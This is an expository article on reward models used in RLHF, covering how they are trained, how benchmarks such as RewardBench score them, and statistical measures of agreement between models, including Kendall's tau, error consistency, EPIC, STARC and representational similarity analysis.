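# How far reward models agree, and what explains their agreement

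## What reward models are and why two of them can disagree

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which should be higher the more people would like the response. Developers use reward models because training a language model needs far more judgements than people can supply. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, traces the idea from 2017 experiments with games and robots, through a 2018 proposal to capture human preferences in a dedicated model, to the systems OpenAI trained to summarise text in 2020 and to follow instructions in 2022. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

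Two reward models can serve the same purpose, get the same score on the standard test and still rank the same responses differently. This is partly because of how developers build them and partly because of what the test measures.

### From language model to reward model

The starting point is a base model: a language model that has already gone through pretraining on a large body of text, and often through instruction tuning as well. Its last layer turns the network's internal state into a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. To make a reward model, the developer takes that layer off and attaches one with a single output. *CRISP* (2026), which describes two reward models for cultural propriety, gives the usual recipe:

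r(x, y) = w · h + b

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and h is the list of numbers that the network computes at the last token of the response. The new layer consists of w and b, which start at random values. Training then adjusts this layer and the whole network beneath it. In a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from Meta, the new layer has about four thousand parameters, and the rest come from the base model.

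The training material is preference data: pairs of responses to the same prompt, each pair with a label for the better one. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, describe the typical arrangement, in which crowdworkers interpret guidelines that the developer has written. Language models now do much of the labelling too. The labels enter training through a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

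P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = sigmoid(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid turns any gap in scores into a probability. A gap of zero gives one half, and a large positive gap gives nearly one.

Suppose the prompt asks why the sky is blue. One response explains how air scatters sunlight and gets a score of 2.0. Another says the colour is a reflection of the sea and gets 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that 82% of comparisons would favour the first response. Training lowers −log P over the labelled pairs, where P is the probability the model gives to the labeller's choice. If the labeller chose the first response, this pair contributes a loss of 0.20. If the labeller chose the second, the loss is 1.70 and the correction to the network is more than four times as strong. A pair that the model already orders correctly with a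 gap of 5 has almost no further influence on training.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that only the gap between the two scores enters the formula. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would fit the label just as well. Training therefore doesn't fix the constant that could be added to all of a prompt's scores, which complicates comparing raw scores.

Preference data train a reward model only to rank the responses in each labelled pair. How the model ranks other responses depends on how it generalises, and two models that fit the same labels equally well may generalise differently.

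### Where the scores go

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained (the policy) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy's parameters to favor responses with higher scores. Best-of-N sampling takes less compute and leaves the parameters unchanged: the policy writes N candidates and the user gets the one with the highest score. Developers also use reward models to filter training data. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term rejection sampling for one version of this, in which a model writes many responses and those the reward model ranks highest become training data for a later round.

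How much a disagreement matters depends on how the reward models are used. In best-of-N sampling, two reward models that differ only in how they rank the poor candidates lead to the same answer. In PPO, the same difference can change the training signal, because the poor candidates' scores also affect the updates.

### What can differ between two reward models

The base model may come from Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen or a less common family, and the developer may use it straight from pretraining or after several stages of tuning. Its size can range from about 350 million parameters to more than 70 billion. Preference datasets vary even more in size. Malik and colleagues trained on 80,000 pairs from the company Skywork and on the Tulu mixture, which has 270,000 pairs labeled by the language model GPT-4o. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that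 InternLM2-7B-Reward was trained on more than 2.4 million pairs. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used 26 million pairs for a later series of models.

Some developers depart from the plain Bradley–Terry recipe. ArmoRM, a public model on a Llama 3 base, predicts 19 qualities, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second network combines them into one score, with weights that depend on the prompt.

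Two reward models can also differ because of their training settings. The random seed determines the new layer's starting values and the order in which the pairs arrive. The learning rate and the number of passes through the data can matter a great deal. Malik and colleagues varied these two settings while keeping the base model and preference data the same, and got average scores on their benchmark from 49.8 to 63.5.

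The developer also affects agreement, since a team tends to carry its data, code and habits from one model to the next. A developer may also want its model to disagree with others. Gehrmann argues that reward models that judge refusals or toxicity reflect one organisation's policies and so are not comparable with anyone else's. That is persuasive for models that companies build for their own products, but less so for public models, many of which train on the same few open datasets and compete on the same leaderboard.

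### What RewardBench measures, and what it leaves open

That leaderboard belongs to RewardBench, which the research institute Ai2 launched in March 2024. *RewardBench* (2024) describes a collection of trios, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports 2,985 prompts in four categories (Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning). Some coding items pair a correct program with a buggy one, and some safety items test whether a model scores a refusal above a compliant answer. Under the scoring rule in Ai2's *RewardBench* announcement, a model gets a win when it scores the chosen response higher than the rejected one.

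This is accuracy against labels, which engineers sometimes call "preference agreement". It compares one reward model with a set of labels, whereas agreement between two reward models involves no labels.

Two reward models can be equally accurate and still rank responses differently, because they may err on different items. Suppose each model orders 93% of RewardBench's pairs correctly and so gets about 209 wrong. The two never disagree on the test if they err on the same pairs, but they disagree on about 418 pairs, or 14% of the benchmark, if their errors do not overlap.

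The test also skips most comparisons. For example, a benchmark with four responses to one prompt, a, b, c and d, might check only that a beats d. If one model ranks them a, b, c, d from best to worst and another ranks them c, a, d, b, both pass. Yet they disagree on three of the six pairs, and best-of-4 sampling would return a with the first model and c with the second.

RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues published in 2025, narrows the gap a little. It has 1,865 prompts, mostly unpublished questions from real users, in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, math, safety, focus and ties. Outside the ties domain, a model must score one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing yields 25% instead of the 50% it yields with pairs. The order of the three incorrect responses still doesn't affect the result. The ties domain covers questions with several right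 answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well on these if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and keeps the scores of the right answers fairly close together.

Reward models with equal average scores can have different strengths. Malik and colleagues trained two reward models on the same combined preference data, one starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a tuned Llama derivative, and the other from the pretrained Qwen 2.5 7B. Both average 68.2 on RewardBench 2, but the Tulu-based model scores 57.9 on math and 89.8 on safety, while the Qwen-based model scores 68.3 and 83.1. The math scores imply that the Qwen-based model picked the right response on at least 19 of the 183 math prompts where the Tulu-based model did not.

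Public reward models can also score almost the same on one benchmark and differ widely on another. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 scores 93.1 on RewardBench, and the later Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B scores 93.4. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can detect subtle differences in content when the style of the responses varies, Liu and colleagues report 64.7 for the older model and 81.6 for the newer one. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports 72.1 for the older model, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it exceeds nine points with either figure.

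Black and colleagues (2022) use the term *model multiplicity* for the general case, where many models reach the same accuracy on a task but differ in their individual predictions or inner workings. People then cannot use accuracy to choose among them, and whoever picks a model also gets its particular errors.

The same reward model can give slightly different results when it is run differently, so small differences on a leaderboard deserve little weight. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* reports that changing how many responses a computer processes at once moved a strong model's accuracy from 76.4% to 77.6% on 985 prompts. It puts the unavoidable error on most such results at 1 to 3%.

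The evidence is mixed on how well these scores predict a reward model's usefulness. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that, among the top models of 2024, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with results after RLHF. Across 31 leading open models, Liu and colleagues found that a rise in RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 brought no consistent gain on newer benchmarks. RewardBench 2 does better in one setting, best-of-N sampling, where its scores correlated at 0.87 with performance across 113 reward models.

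### Public reward models in late 2026

Most public reward models from 2024 and 2025 are the scalar models described above. A newer kind, the generative reward model, keeps the language model's ability to write and uses it to produce an assessment before giving a verdict. The table lists prominent examples of both.

| Model or series | Developer | Base model | Parameters | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
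| Skywork-Reward v0.2 | Skywork | Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 | 27B, 8B | Scalar |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Skywork | Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2, Qwen3 | 0.6B to 8B | Scalar |
| QRM | nicolinho | Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 | 27B, 8B | Scalar |
| GRM | Ray2333 | Llama 3, Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 | 2B to 8B | Scalar |
| ArmoRM | RLHFlow | Llama 3 | 8B | Scalar |
| INF-ORM | INF Tech | Llama 3.1 | 70B | Scalar |
| InternLM2-Reward | InternLM Team | InternLM2 | 1.8B to 20B | Scalar |
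| RM-RB2 | Ai2 | Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B | Scalar |
| Qwen3-Nemotron GenRM | NVIDIA | Qwen3 | 32B, 235B | Generative |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra GenRM | NVIDIA | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550B | Generative |

Several of the developers' names are those of individual accounts on Hugging Face, the site where most of these models are available for download.

The largest recent releases come from NVIDIA. Its 235-billion-parameter model, described in *Qwen3 Nemotron 235B A22B GenRM 2603* (2026), is built on a Qwen3 base. Three months later, NVIDIA released a successor built on an early version of its own Nemotron 3 Ultra. The successor reads a conversation and two candidate responses, rates each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and uses a 1 to 6 scale to score which is better and by how much (NVIDIA, 2026). By October 2026, the company had trained a more efficient variant to help align its next models (*Nemotron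 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 2026).

Evaluators that write out their reasoning have also overtaken scalar models on benchmarks. The best Skywork-Reward-V2 model scores 86.5 on RewardBench 2, while *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports 90.7 for a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that judges responses against written criteria. However, scalar models are easier to compare because they score each response independently, and so put any set of responses in one consistent order, which a model that judges pairs may not do.

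Researchers also still use them routinely. *RRC* (August 2026) trained new scalar and generative reward models on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, and *RightDiff* (November 2026) used ArmoRM and InternLM2-7B-Reward for comparison.

Many of the models in the table are related, despite their different names. Liu and colleagues examined the top 20 models on RewardBench in 2025 and found that 16 directly or indirectly shared a base model or had been trained on very similar data. The leaderboard changed little that year. Christian and colleagues recorded three Gemma 2 models of 27 billion parameters at ranks 2, 3 and 5 in January, and three Llama 3.1 models of 8 billion at ranks 10, 11 and 12. By September, according to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), each of the six had dropped one place. Models on the leaderboard that share a base model often also share a size, a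 developer or a dataset, so a similarity between two of them has several possible causes.

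## How agreement between two sets of scores is measured

Two reward models can rank the same responses in the same order even if their scores differ by 20 points on every response. Training does not fix the overall level of the scores, and their scale depends on more than preferences. A useful measure of agreement must ignore both level and scale but still detect differences in what the models reward.

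### What the scores do not fix

Take a reward model r and add to its scores a number that depends only on the prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)

Adding a constant C(x) to every score for prompt x doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss, pairwise accuracy or any best-of-N choice, because these depend only on the gaps between scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that this causes a problem when several reward models are combined by taking the minimum or median of their scores. If each model has its own C(x), the minimum may simply come from the model with the lowest constant. They add a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each labelled pair towards zero. Models trained on ratings of single responses don't need this penalty, because each rating gives the score a target value.

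Doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged but changes the loss, because it changes the predicted preferences. When the gap between two scores grows from 1.5 to 3, the predicted share of comparisons favouring the higher-scoring response rises from 82% to 95%. The scale of the scores reflects the model's confidence, which depends on the noise in the labels and the length of training as well as on the preferences themselves.

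Public reward models differ greatly in the mean and variance of their scores. Christian and colleagues had ten of them score the same tokens as answers to a question that asked for one word. The mean score was −30.4 for Skywork's first 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, −9.3 for its second version, which has the same base model, and 16.6 for QRM's Llama model. The variance ranged from less than 0.001 to 12.0. A score of 0 would be far above average for the first Skywork model but far below average for QRM's.

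### Why pooling prompts misleads

Adding the same constant to all of a model's scores does not change its correlation coefficient with another model, but adding a different constant for each prompt can. The table shows the scores that three invented models give to three responses to each of two prompts.

| Prompt and response | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, response a | 1 | 3 | 11 |
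| Prompt 1, response b | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Prompt 1, response c | 3 | 1 | 13 |
| Prompt 2, response a | 11 | 13 | 1 |
| Prompt 2, response b | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| Prompt 2, response c | 13 | 11 | 3 |

Models A and B rank the responses to each prompt in exactly opposite order, yet their correlation over all six rows is 0.95, because both give higher scores to everything under prompt 2. Models A and C rank the responses to each prompt identically, but their correlation over all six rows is −0.95. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

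Real scores show a milder form of this effect. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts and compared the results with reference scores. The pooled correlation was 0.47, but the correlation within prompts was 0.27. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The response GPT-5 scored highest also had the highest reference score on 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for a random pick.

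GPT-5 was acting there as a prompted judge. The best evidence on reward models themselves comes from *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), which estimated what share of the variation in scores lies between prompts. On HelpSteer2, a public set of responses rated by people, the share was 0.34 to 0.64 for six reward models with seven to eight billion parameters. It was −0.01, effectively zero, for the human ratings of the same responses. On the older HelpSteer set, the share was 0.45 to 0.65 for 18 models and 0.26 for the human ratings.

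On HelpSteer, the prompt-level part carries some information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used the six models to pick the best 30% of responses from a pool spanning many prompts. They then subtracted each prompt's mean score, which they estimated from separately generated responses, and picked again. This did not change the order of responses within any prompt, but the average human rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a 0-to-4 scale.

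But some of the variation in scores between prompts does not depend on the prompt text. When one fixed instruction replaced every prompt, the scores still clustered substantially by original prompt, presumably because responses to the same question are similar in topic and form. With the fixed instruction, the models' mean scores per original prompt had almost no correlation with the human means. Two reward models could share this pattern, and a pooled correlation would count it as agreement.

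Whether to pool scores across prompts therefore depends on how the scores will be used. Someone who filters a large dataset with a single cut-off needs to know whether two models agree across prompts. Someone who uses best-of-N sampling, or who wants to know whether two models prefer the same responses, should measure agreement within each prompt and then average over prompts. Eisenstein and colleagues do this with five responses per prompt, and *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) does it with 100 responses to each of 50 prompts.

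### Correlations, pairs and top choices

Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves. For scores aᵢ and bᵢ with means ā and b̄, it is

ρ = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²)

It runs from −1 to 1 and doesn't change if one model's scores are all shifted by the same amount or multiplied by a positive number. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so any transformation that keeps the order leaves it unchanged. Kendall's tau counts pairs. With n responses there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and

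τ = (pairs ordered alike − pairs ordered oppositely) / (all pairs)

Suppose model A ranks five responses 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and model B ranks the same five 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. These scores would produce those ranks:

| Response | Score from A | Score from B | Rank from A | Rank from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1 | 2 |
| b | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 | 1 |
| c | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3 | 3 |
| d | 0.1 | 0.0 | 4 | 5 |
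| e | 0.0 | 0.1 | 5 | 4 |

The models disagree on the order of two of the ten pairs, a with b and d with e, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Spearman's correlation is 0.8 and Pearson's is 0.99. Pearson's is so high because it depends on the size of score differences, and both reversals are between responses with nearly equal scores. For the same reason, one garbled response that both models score at −30 can bring Pearson's correlation close to 1 even if the models disagree about the rest. A correlation of 0.6 can therefore mean quite different things in two studies that use different coefficients.

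Tau is the easiest to interpret. Without ties, the two models order each pair either the same way or opposite ways, and the share they order the same way is (1 + τ)/2. A tau of 0.6 means the models agree on 80% of pairs, and a tau of 0 means they agree on 50%, the level expected by chance.

Tau can be well below 1 even between two reward models trained with the same configuration. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained small reward models with an unchanged configuration, the new models ordered only 81% to 85% of within-prompt pairs as the originals had, which corresponds to a tau of 0.62 to 0.70 if there are no ties. These models had 1.7 billion parameters and a modest amount of training data, and larger ones may vary less between training runs. Still, a tau of 0.65 between two models from different developers is hard to interpret without knowing how far each would agree with a retrained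 copy of itself.

Best-of-N sampling returns only the highest-scoring response. In the example, using model A would return response a, and using model B would return response b. The natural measure of agreement here is the share of prompts on which both models score the same response highest. With N responses per prompt, its chance level is 1/N.

Tau is a weak indicator of whether two models pick the same best response. If two models rank 100 responses identically except for the order of the top two, they disagree on one pair of 4,950, so tau is 0.9996, but they return different answers. Conversely, two models that share a favourite among five responses but rank the other four in reverse order have a tau of −0.2 and return the same answer. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models handle diverse preferences, reports both pairwise and best-of-N accuracy because a single ranking error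 can be enough to fail a best-of-N item.

Measuring agreement only on the top choice also misses differences in how the other options are ranked. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent behaves perfectly while A is available, but if A becomes unavailable, it chooses C, the user's least favourite option.

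Ties also need a rule. The common variant tau-b divides by √((N − T₁)(N − T₂)) instead of by N, where N is the number of pairs and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs that each model ties. Reward models often produce ties because they compute scores with limited precision. In the two-billion-parameter Gemma model that Christian and colleagues examined, the scores of the top tokens move in steps of 1/32, such as 4.281, 4.312 and 4.344, and several tokens share a score. The rule for ties can change the measured agreement considerably. In Landesberg's data, GPT-5 gave equal scores to about two thirds of the pairs. Its order matched the reference on 67.6% of the pairs that neither side tied, but agreement falls to 55.2% if each unresolved tie counts as half a match.

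### Agreement that comes from being right

Accurate reward models agree partly because they both usually pick the response labelled better. Suppose two models each do so in 90% of pairs. With only two options, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, that happens in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of pairs. Even if their errors never overlap, they agree in 80%.

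Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, faced this problem when they compared image classifiers with people. They used Cohen's kappa, a statistic that psychologists apply to pairs of human raters, on the record of which answers were right and which were wrong:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models with accuracies p₁ and p₂ make errors independently, their expected agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). For two models that are each 90% accurate, this is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, or 82%. A measure called error consistency compares the observed agreement with this expected agreement.

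| Share of each model's errors that the other also makes | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | −0.11 |
| One tenth, as independence predicts | 82% | 0 |
| Half | 90% | 0.44 |
| All | 100% | 1 |

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, proved that kappa can be read as a rate of copying when two models are equally accurate. For example, kappa would be 0.44 if one model copied the other's result on 44% of items and answered independently on the rest.

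They also describe kappa's limitations. It is undefined if both models are perfect and zero if only one is. Unequal accuracies also limit how high it can be. A model that is 95% accurate and one that is 75% accurate can agree on at most 80% of pairs, and they would agree on 72.5% if their errors were independent, so kappa can't exceed 0.27 even if the better model's errors are all shared. Estimates of kappa are also noisy. In their simulations, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items, and many categories of reward-model benchmarks have fewer items than that.

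Kendall's tau also corrects for chance, but its baseline is weaker than that of error consistency. Two models that order pairs by flipping coins agree on half of them, and using 50% as the expected agreement in the kappa formula gives 2 × (observed agreement) − 1, which is tau. Two independent models with 90% accuracy therefore have a tau of 0.64 and an error consistency of 0. Their agreement is real, but it comes entirely from both models usually being right. Separating this kind of agreement from shared errors requires labels. A question such as what the greatest thing in the world is has no correct label, so tau can't distinguish a sensible shared preference from a shared quirk.

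Another way to set aside correct answers is to look only at items that both models get wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, find that two language models usually choose the same wrong answer on these items more often than chance. With k options and random errors, the chance level is 1/(k − 1), or one third for four options. On chosen-versus-rejected pairs like those in RewardBench, there is only one wrong answer, so any two reward models agree on 100% of the items that both get wrong and this measure is uninformative. A more informative measure for pairs is the number that both models get wrong divided by the number that at least one gets wrong. For two models that are each 90% accurate, this is about 5% if their errors are independent and 33% if half of each model's errors are shared.

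On the four-response items of RewardBench 2, two models that both err can choose different wrong answers, so their agreement on a wrong answer is informative. They would agree one-third of the time if they chose among the three wrong responses at random, but this baseline is too low when models tend to choose one wrong response more than the others. Suppose 80% of the models that err choose the same long, confident but false response and the rest divide equally between the other two. Two unrelated models that both err will then agree 66% of the time. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, handle this by estimating the chance level for each question from all the other models in their study. That requires a large collection of models, and any bias the whole collection shares becomes part of the baseline.

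*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAPA, a measure that uses the probabilities models assign to the options, not just their choices. Two models that give one option 49% and 51% choose differently, but CAPA treats them as nearly identical. If there are two options and CAPA uses choices instead of probabilities, it reduces to error consistency. A reward model's scores can be converted to probabilities with the sigmoid, but then the scale of the scores matters again, because doubling all of a model's scores would change its CAPA with every other model.

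### EPIC and STARC

Researchers in reinforcement learning asked which differences between two reward functions could change what an agent should do, and built distance measures that exclude all the others.

Gleave and colleagues call their distance EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It applies to an agent that moves from a state s to a state s′ by an action a and receives a reward R(s, a, s′) at each step, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change the best policy. Neither does potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step, for any function Φ of the state. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which the agent doesn't choose.

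EPIC first removes the shaping by replacing R with a canonical version:

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions, and E is the average over them. The second step computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of transitions and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by scale and shaping, 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

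For a language model that answers one prompt and stops, most of this falls away. The state is the prompt x, the action is the response y, and nothing comes afterwards, so γ can be set to 0. The shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) becomes −Φ(x), a number that depends only on the prompt. That is the constant C(x) once more. In the canonical formula the two terms with γ vanish, which leaves

r(x, y) − E[r(x, Y)]

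or the score minus the prompt's mean score. Adding C(x) raises both by the same amount, so it drops out. For single responses, then, EPIC is the correlation of scores after subtracting each prompt's mean, written as a distance. In the table with two prompts, models A and B are at distance 1 and models A and C at distance 0, as they should be. Landesberg's within-prompt correlation of 0.27 corresponds to a distance of 0.60.

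EPIC is stricter than a comparison of rankings in that it allows only one scale factor for each model, not one for each prompt. Suppose a fourth model D orders every response as model A does but has gaps ten times as large on prompt 2 as on prompt 1. The correlation after centring is 0.77 and the distance is 0.34, although both models would pick the same response every time. This difference does not affect best-of-N sampling, but it can matter in policy training, because the policy maximises an average over prompts and the size of the gaps determines whether an improvement on one prompt is worth a loss on another.

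If the EPIC distance between two reward functions is small, a policy that is optimal for one is guaranteed to lose only a limited amount under the other. The limit includes a factor K that grows when optimal policies reach transitions that are rare in the set used for the comparison. For text, a policy trained hard against a reward model may write responses that an ordinary sample almost never contains, which makes K so large that the guarantee is useless in practice.

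Another objection to EPIC's averaging step, raised in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), is that the step evaluates learned rewards on transitions outside their training data, where they are inaccurate. The equivalent for text would be to compute a prompt's mean score from replies to unrelated prompts. Sampling the replies from a language model given the prompt avoids this problem.

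*STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison), by Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), defines a family of distances between reward functions. Each distance is computed by putting both functions into a canonical form, dividing each by its size, and measuring how far apart the results are. One of the canonical forms subtracts the value of the state under a fixed policy. For a single response, that value is the mean score of the responses the policy writes to the prompt.

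Unlike EPIC, the canonical form also ignores how reward is divided among the next states an action can lead to, as long as the average stays the same. Such changes don't affect how much reward any policy earns on average. Skalse and colleagues prove that their STARC distances are zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies the same way, whereas EPIC can give two such functions a positive distance. They also prove that the distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for a small loss. In small random environments, a STARC distance correlated at 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

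Little of that advantage applies to single responses. A response has one outcome, so reward cannot be moved between next states, and both methods just subtract the prompt's mean. With the same weighting and the usual Euclidean norm, the STARC distance is twice the EPIC distance. The difference between the methods would matter for agents that take many steps with uncertain results.

Gleave and colleagues suggested using their measure to cluster reward models trained with different techniques or data when the true reward is unknown. Larger clusters would be more likely to be correct, they argued, because several methods had arrived at the same result. This argument holds only if the methods tend to make different errors. If most models in a cluster start from the same base model, the cluster may be large only because that base model is popular.

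### Which responses the models score

Every measure in this section also depends on which responses are scored, and a test set with many obviously bad responses makes any two competent models look alike. Suppose two models' rankings of four similar responses are unrelated, so their expected tau is 0. If a fifth response is gibberish and both models rank it last, they agree on all four new pairs, and the expected tau rises to 0.4.

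Researchers can also lower agreement through their choice of responses. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) compares reward models on responses selected because the models disagree about them most. On that set, the models' agreement with a reference judge ranged from 91.6% for a Skywork model built on Gemma 2 to 24.9% for a later Skywork model built on Llama 3.1. When two models disagree about a pair, at most one can match the judge, so the design makes some low figures inevitable. Such a set is useful for finding out which model is right when two disagree, but it can't be used to measure how often models disagree.

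The sensible choice between these extremes is to sample responses like those the reward models will score. These responses change during policy training, so agreement measured at the start may not last.

Reward models with different vocabularies are easy to compare on whole responses, because each model can split the same text into its own tokens. Comparing them is harder in an exhaustive token search, which scores every token in a model's vocabulary as a one-token response. Gemma models have about 256,000 tokens and Llama 3 models about 128,000, and the same token number stands for different text in each family. A comparison across the two families has to match tokens by their text and drop those that only one family has. Two Gemma models could be compared on their full vocabulary, but their tau would then be calculated from a different set of responses than the tau between a Gemma and a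 Llama model.

Most of the tokens in such a list are also poor answers to any question, because they are word fragments, pieces of program code or stretches of blank space. A list of 100,000 tokens contains about five billion pairs, and only 0.01% of those are pairs within the best 1,000 tokens. If two models ranked those 1,000 tokens in exactly opposite orders but agreed on every other pair, tau would still be 0.9998.

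## Representational similarity analysis, from brains to reward models

Measuring Kendall's tau between every pair of reward models in a group produces a square table. Ten models form 45 pairs, and some pairs agree much more than others. To find out why, Christian and colleagues adapted representational similarity analysis (RSA), which neuroscientists use to compare systems through tables of pairwise similarities. Their version differs from the original in ways that affect which statistical tests are valid.

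### Comparing a brain with a network

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures activity in thousands of small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. An artificial network that recognises the same pictures has units instead of voxels, and no one knows which unit, if any, corresponds to which voxel. The same problem arises when comparing two people's brains, or fMRI with recordings from single cells. *Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) proposed a way to compare such systems without matching their parts. Researchers first measure how similar the responses to different stimuli are within each system, and then compare those similarities between systems.

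They first record each system's response to each stimulus. In this invented example, the brain region has four voxels and the network has five units.

| Stimulus | Brain region | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 8, 6, 4, 2 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Dog | 8, 6, 2, 4 | 5, 4, 2, 3, 1 |
| Car | 2, 6, 4, 8 | 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 |
| Bicycle | 4, 8, 2, 6 | 3, 4, 2, 1, 5 |

We cannot correlate the brain's response to the cat with the network's, because the brain's has four numbers and the network's has five, and their orders don't match. But we can compare any two responses within the same system. A common measure of their dissimilarity is 1 minus their Pearson correlation. This measure is 0 for patterns of the same shape, 1 for uncorrelated patterns and 2 for opposite ones. In the brain region, the cat and dog patterns correlate at 0.8, so their dissimilarity is 0.2.

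| Pair of stimuli | Dissimilarity in the brain region | Dissimilarity in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Car, bicycle | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Dog, bicycle | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Cat, bicycle | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Dog, car | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Cat, car | 1.8 | 1.9 |

For each system, the six values fill a representational dissimilarity matrix, which has a row and a column for every stimulus. Its diagonal is all zeros because each stimulus is identical to itself. Each of the six values appears twice, once above the diagonal and once below it.

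The last step is to compare the two matrices. Six dissimilarities make 15 pairs, and the two systems order 14 of them the same way, so tau is (14 − 1)/15 = 0.87. The network groups these stimuli much as the brain region does, and the comparison doesn't require matching units to voxels. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, call this the "representational dissimilarity trick".

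A matrix can also come from a hypothesis. If the region only separated animals from vehicles, the dissimilarity would be 0 for cat and dog, 0 for car and bicycle, and 1 for the other four pairs. Spearman's correlation with the brain region's matrix is 0.83 for this hypothesis and 0.94 for the network. With tau the gap is wider, 0.53 against 0.87, because tau gives no credit for pairs that the hypothesis leaves tied. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend the plain form of tau for this reason. In their simulated data, Spearman's correlation ranked two category hypotheses above the true explanation. The same problem can arise with reward models, because a matrix that records only whether two models share a base model is a category hypothesis.

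Nili and colleagues also estimate a noise ceiling, which is the correlation that the true explanation would reach given the noise in the data. Without it, it is hard to tell whether a low correlation comes from a poor explanation or noisy data. For reward models, the nearest equivalent is the agreement between a model and a copy retrained with a different random seed, since base models and developers cannot explain variation that comes from the seed.

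### Reward models as rows and columns

In the version that Christian and colleagues used, the rows and columns are the reward models themselves. Each entry of the observed matrix is the tau between two models' scores for the same one-token responses. Four theoretical matrices give the similarity that each pair would have if a single factor decided everything:

- Base model: 1 if the two models have the same base model, otherwise 0.
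- Developer: 1 if they have the same developer, otherwise 0.
- Size: 1 / (1 + difference in billions of parameters).
- RewardBench rank: 1 / (1 + difference in rank).

They then flattened each matrix into a single column of numbers and fitted a regression:

τᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁·baseᵢⱼ + β₂·developerᵢⱼ + β₃·sizeᵢⱼ + β₄·rankᵢⱼ + errorᵢⱼ

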